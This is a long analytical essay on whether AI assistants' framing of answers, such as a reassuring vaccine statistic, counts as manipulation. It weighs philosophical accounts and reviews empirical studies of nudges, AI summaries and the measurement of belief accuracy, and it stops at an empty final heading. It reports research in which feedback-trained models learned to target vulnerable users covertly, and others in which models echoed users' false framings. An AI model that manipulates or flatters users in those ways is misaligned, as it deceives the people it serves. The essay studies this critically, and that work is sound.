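Consider four versions of an assistant that answers questions about a vaccine and the disease it prevents:

- **Correction:** The developer knows that users overestimate the vaccine's risk. The assistant says "999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects" because tests show that this wording brings their estimates closer to the truth.
- **Uptake:** The assistant uses the same sentence, but the developer chose it to get more people vaccinated.
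- **Engagement:** Training rewarded whatever kept users chatting, and the assistant came to use the same sentence. The vaccine happens to be safe.
- **Fear:** The assistant describes a rare death from the disease so vividly that users become far more afraid than the danger warrants. More of them now correctly believe that the disease is riskier than the vaccine.

If the reassuring sentence produces more true beliefs than a plain answer with both figures, without producing more irrational ones, the verdicts are roughly as follows.

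| Test | Correction | Uptake | Engagement | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veridicality Condition | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Not-More-Irrationality Condition | Met | Met | Met | Not met if a plain answer leaves fewer irrational beliefs |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if users can't easily tell that the wording steers them | Manipulative, especially if the aim is hidden too | Doubtful, since perhaps nobody intended to hide anything | Not manipulative if the scare tactic is obvious |
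| Too little appeal to reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulative so far as the frame replaces reflection | Same as Correction | Same as Correction | Manipulative |
| Falling short of ideals (Noggle, Barnhill) | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if the developer thinks the reassurance is accurate | Not manipulative, since nobody is trying to lower users' standards | Manipulative if the developer knows the fear is excessive |
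| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the wording helps | Manipulative if only uptake mattered | Manipulative | Manipulative if the developer cared only about the effect |

The correction and uptake cases involve the same sentence and the same users, so any test based only on results must treat them alike. Sunstein's account does too, because the sentence affects the reader in the same way whatever the developer wanted. Klenk's account can distinguish them, because a developer who chose the wording to help users see how rare the harm is cares about revealing a reason, while one who cared only about the number of vaccinations doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Radim Belohrad thinks that hiding one's intention can be enough for manipulation. On his view, a user who thought the assistant was only informing her might have a complaint in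 the uptake case even if she had noticed the cheerful tone.

The correction case looks the most innocent, but it resembles what Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls rational manipulation. Someone who wants to persuade you of a claim she considers true and well supported leaves out a fact because you might mistake it for strong evidence against the claim. The developer in the correction case has much the same motive, but gives users every fact and avoids only wording that might mislead them.

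The accounts disagree most about wording selected to keep a user engaged. Such wording can be accurate and give her a true belief, without anyone trying to deceive her or make her reason badly. Klenk would still call the influence manipulative, because the wording was selected for its effect on how long she stays. This seems reasonable, since the same process would have given her a false belief if that had kept her chatting longer.

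### Can a nudge meet both conditions and still manipulate?

The fear case fails the second condition only if a plain answer would leave users with fewer irrational beliefs. Suppose that, of 100 users who read a plain answer, 60 follow the evidence and correctly conclude that the disease is riskier than the vaccine. The other 40 dismiss the disease because a friend recovered from it easily. After the frightening answer, the 60 still believe the conclusion because of the evidence, and the 40 now agree only because they are terrified. True beliefs rise from 60 to 100, while irrational ones stay at 40. The nudge meets both conditions, but an assistant that deliberately made 40 people more afraid than the danger warranted surely manipulated them.

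A defender of Miyazono can reply that he was answering a narrower objection. He lists several complaints about nudges, including that they bypass reasoning and threaten autonomy, and says that only the exploitation of irrational biases is directly relevant to his argument. On this reading, the conditions show that a nudge is acceptable as a way of improving beliefs, and manipulation remains a separate objection. This position is consistent, but it means a developer can't answer a charge of manipulation by showing that the nudge met both conditions.

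Alternatively, a defender could admit that some justified nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several authors, including Sunstein, who argue that a manipulative nudge can sometimes be morally justified. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum agree that manipulation can be justified in extreme circumstances, but insist that it still does harm, which must be weighed against the benefits.

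In the engagement case, one could instead say that Miyazono never meant to justify such a system, because he describes epistemic paternalists as consciously trying to improve people's beliefs, and a system that maximises engagement isn't doing that. But then the justification depends partly on the developer's aim, which the conditions leave out.

A defender could avoid relying on aims by applying the conditions to the rule that selects the wording. Suppose an assistant always uses the most engaging wording, and a developer tests this rule on ten questions. On four of them it adds 15 true beliefs per 100 users, and on the other six it removes 20. Across the ten questions, the average is a loss of 6 true beliefs per 100 users, so the rule fails the Veridicality Condition even though the vaccine answer passes. Testing the rule is a better way to judge an assistant than testing a single answer,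 but it still allows a rule that reliably produces true beliefs by frightening people.

Some defenders of nudges argue that choosing a frame can't be manipulative because every answer has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man riding a crowded subway to a job interview. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

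The story shows that an unavoidable kind of influence can still be wrong when someone uses it deliberately. But the bump is wrong largely because it harms the rival. If the man had nudged a stranger away from the closing door, few people would object. The developer in the correction case is more like a man nudging a stranger away from the door, except that users have time to read an explanation and the stranger doesn't.

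### Would the nudge survive being announced?

Thaler and Sunstein suggest a publicity test for nudges, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this test, a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. *Nudging Within Political Liberalism* lists other authors, including the philosopher Luc Bovens, who make transparency a condition for acceptable nudging.

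One can ask whether the nudger could defend the influence openly, or whether it would still work once people knew about it. The developer in the correction case could easily say, "We mention the unharmed first because most people overestimate this risk." A health agency could admit that it wants more people to get vaccinated. A nudger would find it much harder to admit to choosing words that keep people chatting, or to frightening them more than the danger warrants. These examples don't show whether the wording would have the same effect once people knew its purpose.

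The test also leaves open how much the nudger has to disclose. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it doesn't have to, because people already understand roughly what the warnings are for. They say the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to alcohol.

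Experiments suggest that some nudges still work when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave people a form with a default option for a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced what people chose. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) studied a default for contributions to climate protection and found that telling participants about its possible influence, its purpose or both didn't significantly weaken its effect.

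Both experiments tested defaults, which people may knowingly keep to save effort or because they see them as recommendations. A user who learns that an assistant chose "999 in 1,000" because it sounds reassuring has less reason to let the wording influence her.

Disclosing a nudge could also turn it into an explanation. If an assistant adds that people tend to overestimate the risk, it gives the user new evidence. If it explains that the other wording would have been "1 in 1,000 has severe side effects", it gives her both frames. She might then become more confident for good reasons.

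Researchers could test whether a frame still influences users who know about it. They would give one group the positive wording and another the negative wording, and tell both that a developer chose the words for their effect. Two more groups would read the same answers without this notice. If the two wordings affected users differently only when the notice was absent, the frame had depended on users being unaware of it.

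An influence that still works after it is disclosed isn't necessarily innocent, however. Mike could tell Janice that he is guilt-tripping her and still make her feel terrible. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk considers it especially pernicious that the ads work even though she understands them.

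Telling users that they are talking to an AI is a much weaker disclosure, because they still don't learn why the assistant chose its words. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that this disclosure doesn't prevent manipulation, and cites evidence that such labels can increase people's trust in a system.

### Manipulation without intention

Noggle, Barnhill, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum all assume that a manipulator intends something. An AI assistant may not have intentions in the sense these philosophers mean, or at all. It could still influence millions of people in ways that would be manipulative if a person did the same.

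One solution is to look at the developer's intentions. This works well when a company instructs its assistant to make its products sound safe, because someone there decided to influence users. But often nobody chose a particular wording, and the link between a company's plans and a user's experience can be weak. Klenk mentions Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk thinks that even in this case, the link between anyone's intention and the effect on a particular user is tenuous.

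Klenk prefers to ask what function an influence serves. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he argues that YouTube's recommendations don't influence people by accident, because the system recommends one video over another to optimise for engagement, even if no person or machine intended the result. The same reasoning applies to an assistant whose training rewarded longer conversations. It is harder to apply when training rewarded several things at once, such as accuracy, politeness and users' approval, because a cheerful sentence about a vaccine might result from any of them.

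Another approach is to judge a system by its behaviour. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) propose that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", nobody has to decide whether the system really has intentions. But an assistant that repeats a slanted phrase from its training text wouldn't count as manipulative unless its behaviour looked like an attempt to change the user.

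*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, covers persuasion, deception, coercion and exploitation as well as manipulation. It examines which technical features and patterns of interaction allow assistants to influence users harmfully. This broader approach is useful for preventing harm, because a slanted phrase can mislead users whether or not it meets any definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' definition is more useful for distinguishing a system that exploits users from one that is merely badly worded.

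Later experiments have shown why the training objective matters. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. A test of average beliefs could therefore miss manipulation, because gains among the other 98 per cent might hide the damage. The experiment doesn't show how often models target vulnerable people in practice, because its users were simulated.

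Klenk concedes that his account might classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative, since little of what they write may come from an aim to reveal reasons. As a first idea for a practical test, he suggests comparing the method of influence with the one someone would have chosen to reveal reasons. For the vaccine question, a developer could compare the assistant's usual answer with that of a version trained to help users understand the risk. If the usual answer gives only the reassuring figure and the other adds the risk from the disease, something other than helping users understand may explain the usual wording.

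But matching answers don't prove that the assistant isn't manipulating users. Gorin's politician gives the same sound arguments as an honest candidate would, as long as those arguments win votes. To tell them apart, we would have to see what she does when a bad argument would win more votes. Similarly, a developer could ask the assistant about a dangerous medicine and see whether it still chooses the reassuring frame.

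## How far do assistants' frames move what people believe?

A frame that changes nobody's belief can't meet Miyazono's Veridicality Condition. Researchers disagree about whether nudges in general have much effect, and most of the evidence is about behaviour. Experiments on AI-written text are fewer and more recent, and the main ones measured opinions, intentions or willingness to buy something.

### Do nudges have much effect at all?

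The disagreement centres on *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled 447 effects from 212 earlier publications. It found an average effect of 0.43, measured by Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. On an IQ test, where the standard deviation is 15 points, a d of 0.43 would be a difference of about six and a half points.

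That average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 0.31 if this publication bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they headlined the uncorrected 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several models of the bias, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. They got an average of 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

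The results are weakest for nudges that work through information, the kind that most resembles framing. When Maier and colleagues analyzed these nudges separately, the average effect fell from 0.25 to 0.00 after correction. The data were about 34 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it wasn't. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers health messages about what other people do, similar to the message Minnesota sent its taxpayers. Across 89 studies, the small average effect also disappeared after correction.

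Trials with no missing results support the same conclusion. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) describes a comparison between published experiments and all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published experiments and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which were about twenty times as large.

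A nudge can work even when the average effect is low. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the most extreme food studies in the meta-analysis. In one, diners ate much more pasta when a cafeteria served larger portions, an effect of 3.08. In another, people were less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed such dishes in a separate section, an effect of −0.24. The average of these two results, 1.42, would be useless to anyone planning a menu.

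Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a statistical objection to the corrections. Both replies use models in which the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges backfire, yet 91 per cent of the 447 estimates are positive. Under these models, that means researchers left most of the failures unpublished. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and a handful do a lot. The published results alone don't show which explanation is right.

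Maier and colleagues answered a related criticism in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, pointing out that publication bias can distort the apparent spread of effects as well as the average. The critics are still right that the average is a poor guide to any particular nudge. But that doesn't help a developer who wants to use an untested frame, because nobody can yet predict which nudges will work. Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for defaults, but an assistant's choice of wording isn't much like a default.

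All of this evidence is about behaviour, so it can overstate or understate how far framing changes belief. A reassuring sentence might convince someone that a vaccine is safe without getting her to book an appointment. Framing effects on hypothetical choices also look more robust than those of many nudges, since DeKay found such an effect with a large, planned sample. A developer therefore has to test how a frame affects the belief in question.

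Dung argues that as a nudge gets weaker, its benefits usually shrink faster than the objections to it, even though it interferes less. If a developer hides the purpose of a frame from a million users, the secrecy is the same whether the frame corrects 150,000 beliefs or 15,000. Miyazono's conditions set no minimum gain, so they would not distinguish between these two frames.

### What happens when the text comes from an AI?

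Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an assistant can shift opinions when nobody has asked it to persuade. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. Another read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant.

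Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries shifted the average by a tenth of a point, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. This is the most interesting result for assistants, because the slant came from the model's ordinary way of writing, but it is also the least certain. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. The deliberately liberal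 summaries shifted all three groups, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives.

Shu and colleagues tested two events and one model. They found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal slant to summaries of many similar events, but they didn't measure how readers responded to those. The experiment also measured the effect of GPT-4o's summaries only relative to Wikipedia's, which have their own emphasis.

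Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, where people see them without asking for them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) built imitation search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most of the 2,004 participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

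Summaries of benefits made people's attitudes more favourable (d = 0.25), and summaries of harms made them less favourable by about the same amount (d = 0.27). Summaries of harms also affected what people said they would do and which policies they supported (effects a little above 0.20). Summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either, though this difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

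Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI in general. Users who consult an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine may well fit both descriptions. However, participants couldn't click on the results or choose what to search for. The researchers also questioned them right after they had seen the page, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a week.

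Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reported that people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. They also found that models changed the sentiment of the text they summarised in 26.42 per cent of cases, for example from negative to neutral.

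The second figure needs qualification. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the human experiment had only 70 participants. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62 per cent in relative terms. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

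More importantly, the researchers chose reviews whose summaries drastically changed the framing, such as from negative to positive. Changes like that are rare. An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported that four models turned a negative product review into a positive summary only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The 32-point gap therefore shows the effect of drastic changes in framing, and typical summaries may have a far smaller effect.

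The models were also small or old. UC San Diego lists Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo, none of which is close to the leading assistants of 2026. These results don't show whether newer models would follow the tone of a review more faithfully or be better at writing a summary that sells the product.

### Do warnings help?

In these experiments people only read what a model had written. Many people also write with AI and accept its suggestions for continuing a sentence. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people to study what happens when those suggestions favor one side. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes the results.

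In the first experiment, people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some received AI suggestions that favoured testing, and afterwards their views were closer to the AI's position. Others read a list of AI-written arguments for testing before they wrote, and their views shifted less. The second experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons, and people's views again moved towards the AI's position. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

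The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect.

This is evidence against the idea that disclosure makes an influence harmless. Someone who keeps a default after learning its purpose may just be saving effort, but it is harder to justify letting a suggestion change your mind about the death penalty once you know someone has rigged it. Williams-Ceci's explanation is that people tend to adopt opinions they write down, as psychologists have known for decades. If she is right, the result may not apply to a user who only reads that 999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects. A warning might work better for that user because they haven't put the claim into their own words.

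### Was it the wording or the facts?

Most of these experiments changed the evidence as well as the setting. A historian can describe a strike accurately and still choose whether to dwell on the workers' demands or the disruption to the city. Shu and colleagues checked that their summaries were accurate, but accurate summaries can contain different facts. A summary of a review also has to omit some details. Both kinds of summary involve emphasis framing, not equivalency framing.

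Xu and colleagues tested something closer to a pure nudge. GPT-4o wrote each summary using only the twelve results on the page, so people who saw a summary had no more information available than the control group. Each summary still repeated only one side of the case. Some of the underlying claims were also false, and the researchers corrected them at the end for the people who had seen them.

One of their comparisons did isolate the setting. Some participants saw a summary at the top of the page, and others saw the same text in the middle. When the summary was about harms, moving it to the top made attitudes less favourable by a further 0.17. When it was about benefits, the difference was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

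| Experiment | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default summary | Wording and choice of facts | Political opinions | d = 0.14 |
| Xu and colleagues, summary or none | A one-sided selection from facts already on the page | Attitudes to a health topic | d = 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Xu and colleagues, top or middle | Position only | Attitudes to a health topic | d = 0.10 to 0.17 |
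| Alessa and colleagues | Wording and choice of facts, in extreme cases | Stated willingness to buy | 52% to 84% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Arguments suggested during writing | Opinions on social issues | Towards the suggestions |

The comparison that best fits Miyazono's definition therefore produced one of the smallest effects. This is weak evidence that wording matters less than selection, because position on a page isn't wording, and a user who asks an assistant a question usually gets a single answer. But developers shouldn't assume that a reassuring phrase will have the same effect as a one-sided summary. None of these experiments gave people the same figure in two equivalent wordings, as Altay and Mercier did with human-written statements about vaccines.

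### Opinions, purchases and true beliefs

A researcher can apply the Veridicality Condition only to a question with a right answer. "Are strikes an appropriate form of protest?" and "Should the state abolish the death penalty?" don't have answers that everybody would accept. Shu and colleagues can say that GPT-4o made readers slightly more liberal, but not whether it made them right more often.

Similarly, the purchases don't show whether readers were misled about the products, because Alessa and colleagues compared the summaries with the reviews and didn't test the products themselves. If a reviewer was unfair, someone who bought a headset after reading a glowing summary may have been misled about the review but right about the headset.

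Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring a belief that could be true or false, because one of their scales ran from "harmful" to "beneficial". They didn't score the answers against the scientific evidence, but their results suggest that someone should, because the summaries of benefits and the summaries of harms were about equally persuasive. If raw milk is as risky as public health agencies warn, a summary of its benefits moves readers away from the truth about as far as a summary of its harms moves them towards it. An assistant's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence that it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Other experiments do score users' accuracy, and they are better evidence for the Veridicality Condition.

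Their experiment doesn't settle whether either kind of summary made people less rational. Both groups had the same twelve results in front of them, yet their average attitudes ended up about three-quarters of a point apart on a six-point scale. If the results supported only one view of the topic, at least one group's average didn't fit the evidence. But some participants may not have read all twelve results, and others may have taken the summary as a competent judgement of what the results added up to, which Levy would call responding to a recommendation. To decide whether either group had become less rational, the researchers would have needed to work out how favourable an attitude the evidence warranted, and they had no reason to attempt this.

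Suppose, though, that an assistant's wording could shift people's confidence in a true claim as much as these texts shifted opinions. Assume also that users' confidence follows a bell curve, that 50 in every 100 are confident enough to count as believing the claim, and that the frame raises everyone's confidence equally. An effect of 0.14 would then raise the number of believers from 50 to about 56. The uncorrected average for nudges, 0.43, would raise it to 67, and the corrected average, 0.04, only to 52.

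On the same assumptions, the invented rise from 55 to 70 true beliefs per 100 users in the earlier vaccine example would need an effect of about 0.40, almost three times that of GPT-4o's default summaries. Realistic gains from a frame may be closer to five or six extra true beliefs per 100 users than to fifteen, though for a popular assistant that is still a great many people. Such a small gain is also easier to cancel out, since it would disappear if a reassuring frame put off six users in 100 who took it for a sales pitch.

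### When the user supplies the frame

A user who asks "Is this vaccine safe?" and one who asks "Why are they hiding the dangers of this vaccine?" have each framed the subject before the assistant replies, and the assistant may adopt that frame.

Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models*, wrote 320 prompts about ten areas of misinformation and collected 2,560 responses from four leading models of the time. They varied how open-minded the user sounded, why she wanted the answer, what role she claimed and how complex the prompt was. The models were less likely to correct the misinformation when the user sounded closed-minded, claimed to be an expert or wanted help with creative writing.

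The models also differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 74 per cent lower odds of giving a strong correction than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude strongly corrected 80 per cent of a set of prompts (odds of 4 to 1), Gemini would strongly correct about 51 per cent (odds of about 1.04 to 1). Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so the gap may have changed.

*FramingQA* (2026) tests a subtler influence, in which the facts stay the same and only the user's apparent opinion changes. The benchmark covers law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and it puts the slant in the question, in a premise before it, or in both. Among the nine open models tested, those that were fairly accurate on each version could still give different answers to different versions.

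False assumptions are especially likely to go uncorrected when the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives the example of asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. When prompts assumed a falsehood in this way, a small model called Minerva-7B failed to correct it 18 times. When prompts stated the same falsehoods openly and then asked for the truth, it made one to four errors. The model had the right information but tended to use it only when the question called for it. Larger assistants may do better, but it would be sensible to test them with the same kind of prompt.

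These studies measured what models wrote, so they don't show what readers came to believe. Failing to correct a falsehood also goes beyond framing, because it leaves out evidence the user needed. But the results complicate any test of a nudge. If an assistant tends to echo its users, those who already distrust a vaccine will get more alarming answers than those who trust it, and the developer won't have chosen either framing.

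A developer who tests a reassuring sentence only on the question "Is this vaccine safe?" could easily overestimate its benefits. A better test would have some users ask that question and others ask why the vaccine is dangerous, then give half of each group the reassuring sentence and the other half a plain answer with both figures. The reassuring sentence might increase true beliefs among people who asked neutrally but reduce them among suspicious users, whom a developer would most want to reassure.

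## How could the truth of users' beliefs be measured?

To apply the Veridicality Condition, a developer has to find out whether a frame leads more users to true beliefs than the comparison answer does. She could choose claims she knows to be true or false, ask users how confident they are in each, randomly give each user either the framed answer or the comparison answer, ask again, and score the accuracy of their responses. She could ask once more a few weeks later to check whether the effect has faded. Researchers have taken most of these steps with AI-written explanations and conversations, though rarely with frames, and a poor choice at any step can reverse the result.

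### Turning "safe" into a claim with an answer

"Fewer than 1 in 500 people suffer severe side effects from the vaccine" is a better test claim than "The vaccine is safe", because people disagree about how much risk is compatible with safety. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000, the first claim is true, and users' beliefs can be scored against that answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used 120 factual claims from a dataset based on real search questions, including one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place.

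Users then report a credence. Wu and colleagues used a slider from 0 per cent (certainly false) to 100 per cent (certainly true). One person's 80 on such a scale may mean the same as another's 65. Asking about frequencies can help. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), for example, people imagined playing a game 100 times and estimated how often an AI would predict their choice.

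The way the developer frames a question can also affect users' answers. "Fewer than 1 in 500 people suffer severe side effects" means the same as "more than 499 in 500 people don't", but someone who has just read that 999 in 1,000 are unharmed may agree more readily with the second version because it sounds familiar. The developer should show each version to half the users.

Users start with different credences, so asking for these before the answer makes small changes easier to detect. It may also make users stick to their first rating. Wu and colleagues may have strengthened this tendency by marking each person's earlier rating on the second slider. They also blocked the 50 per cent mark so that everyone had to take a side. As a result, an undecided person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having changed her mind.

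Participants may not care much about being right, whereas a parent asking about her own child's vaccine has a great deal at stake. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did not pay one, and it acknowledges that people might weigh an AI's advice differently with more at stake.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before they read anything, but their conversations can still differ afterwards. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both get an uncivil chatbot. The experimenter controls only which chatbot each of them gets, and they will presumably have very different conversations with it. Similarly, a suspicious user might respond to a reassuring sentence by asking for more facts. The experiment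 then measures the effect of starting with that sentence, including the effect of whatever the user asks next. A developer deciding whether to adopt the sentence wants to know this combined effect. To isolate the effect of the wording, she would have to end each conversation after a single reply.

She would also need many users. Suppose a frame raises the share of users who believe a true claim from 50 to 56 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she would need about 1,100 users per group if she asked each user once. For a rise from 50 to 52 per cent, she would need nearly 10,000 per group.

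### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims for which a user's credence is above 0.5 if the claim is true or below 0.5 if it is false. This score is closest to the Veridicality Condition as Miyazono states it, but it treats a user who is 51 per cent sure the same as one who is 99 per cent sure.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated user gives a credence of 0.8 to fifty claims, about forty of them should be true. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because someone who answers 0.5 to every claim on a list that is half true is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true claims from the false ones.

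The Brier score combines both concerns. It is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (credence − truth)²

Lower scores are better. Certainty in a true claim scores 0, certainty in a false one scores 1, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the claim is true or false.

Squaring the distance gives people a reason to report their real credence. Suppose a user is 0.7 confident in a claim. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she reports 1, it is 0.30, which is worse. With the plain distance, her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so a developer who paid people for low scores would be encouraging them to overstate their confidence.

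In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the average Brier score of people who followed a debate between AI systems improved from 0.272 to 0.231. Among those who heard from a single AI consultant, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. The people who were most confident after hearing the consultant were far more confident than their accuracy justified.

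Gains in accuracy can also hide problems with confidence. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from 0.56 to 0.69 after people talked to a language model. Yet those who saw arguments ended with a worse Brier score (0.376) than those who didn't (0.329). *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) therefore scored changes in knowledge and confidence separately when people discussed politics with a chatbot.

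No score of this kind shows whether a user had good reasons for her credence, which requires a different test.

### The same frame can pass or fail on different claims

Suppose the vaccine severely harms 1 person in 1,000, and a developer tests the reassuring frame on two claims. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Credence before | Credence after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
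| "Fewer than 1 in 500 suffer severe side effects" (true) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| "Nobody does" (false) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The frame makes the user more confident in both a true claim and a false one, and the two changes cancel out. Her accuracy doesn't change either, because she leans toward believing the true claim and disbelieving the false one both before and after seeing the frame.

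Testing only the first claim would suggest that the frame had cut the error by three-quarters, while testing only the second would suggest that it had quadrupled the error. If eight claims out of ten were true and behaved like the first, and the rest behaved like the second, the average score would improve from 0.136 to 0.064. If only two behaved like the first, it would worsen from 0.064 to 0.136. A developer who wanted the frame to pass could choose claims that produced that result. An honest developer could do the same by accident, because the reassuring facts in a patient leaflet are the obvious ones to turn into questions.

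The list should instead reflect what users conclude. A developer could ask a separate group to read each answer and write down what they learned. If many wrote that the vaccine had no side effects, that claim should be on the list.

Reporting true and false claims separately also helps. In the example, the user's credences in the true claim and the false one differ by 0.4 both before and after the framing. The frame has made her more willing to accept good news but no better at telling the two claims apart.

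### An assistant that is always right

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows how the choice of test cases can limit what researchers learn. They had 304 American adults judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Some responses had several facts, sources and statistics, and others had one fact and one source. Some hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some used emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and the rest did neither.

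The tone is close to a frame because the researchers changed it without changing the content. But "I'm not sure" also gives the user some information about how far to trust the answer, so the tone isn't purely a matter of presentation.

Across both kinds of task, people moved 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on the 100-point scale after detailed responses than after brief ones. Compared with a hedged tone, a plain tone moved them 5.8 points further and an emphatic tone 3.4 points further. The plain tone also made people more likely to reverse their view, while the emphatic tone had no significant effect on reversals.

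The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. Participants' accuracy on these claims rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent. The researchers had dropped ten people who scored below 50 per cent on them, which may have made the AI's responses look slightly more helpful than they were.

The researchers made the AI always right so that they could study tone and detail without the complication of errors. As a result, any user who moved closer to the AI's answer also moved closer to the truth. A tone that helps people recognise a good answer would get the same result as one that makes them accept any answer. To tell these apart, a developer would need to include some wrong answers, at roughly the rate her assistant gives them in practice, and correct them afterwards.

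### Honest and deceptive explanations

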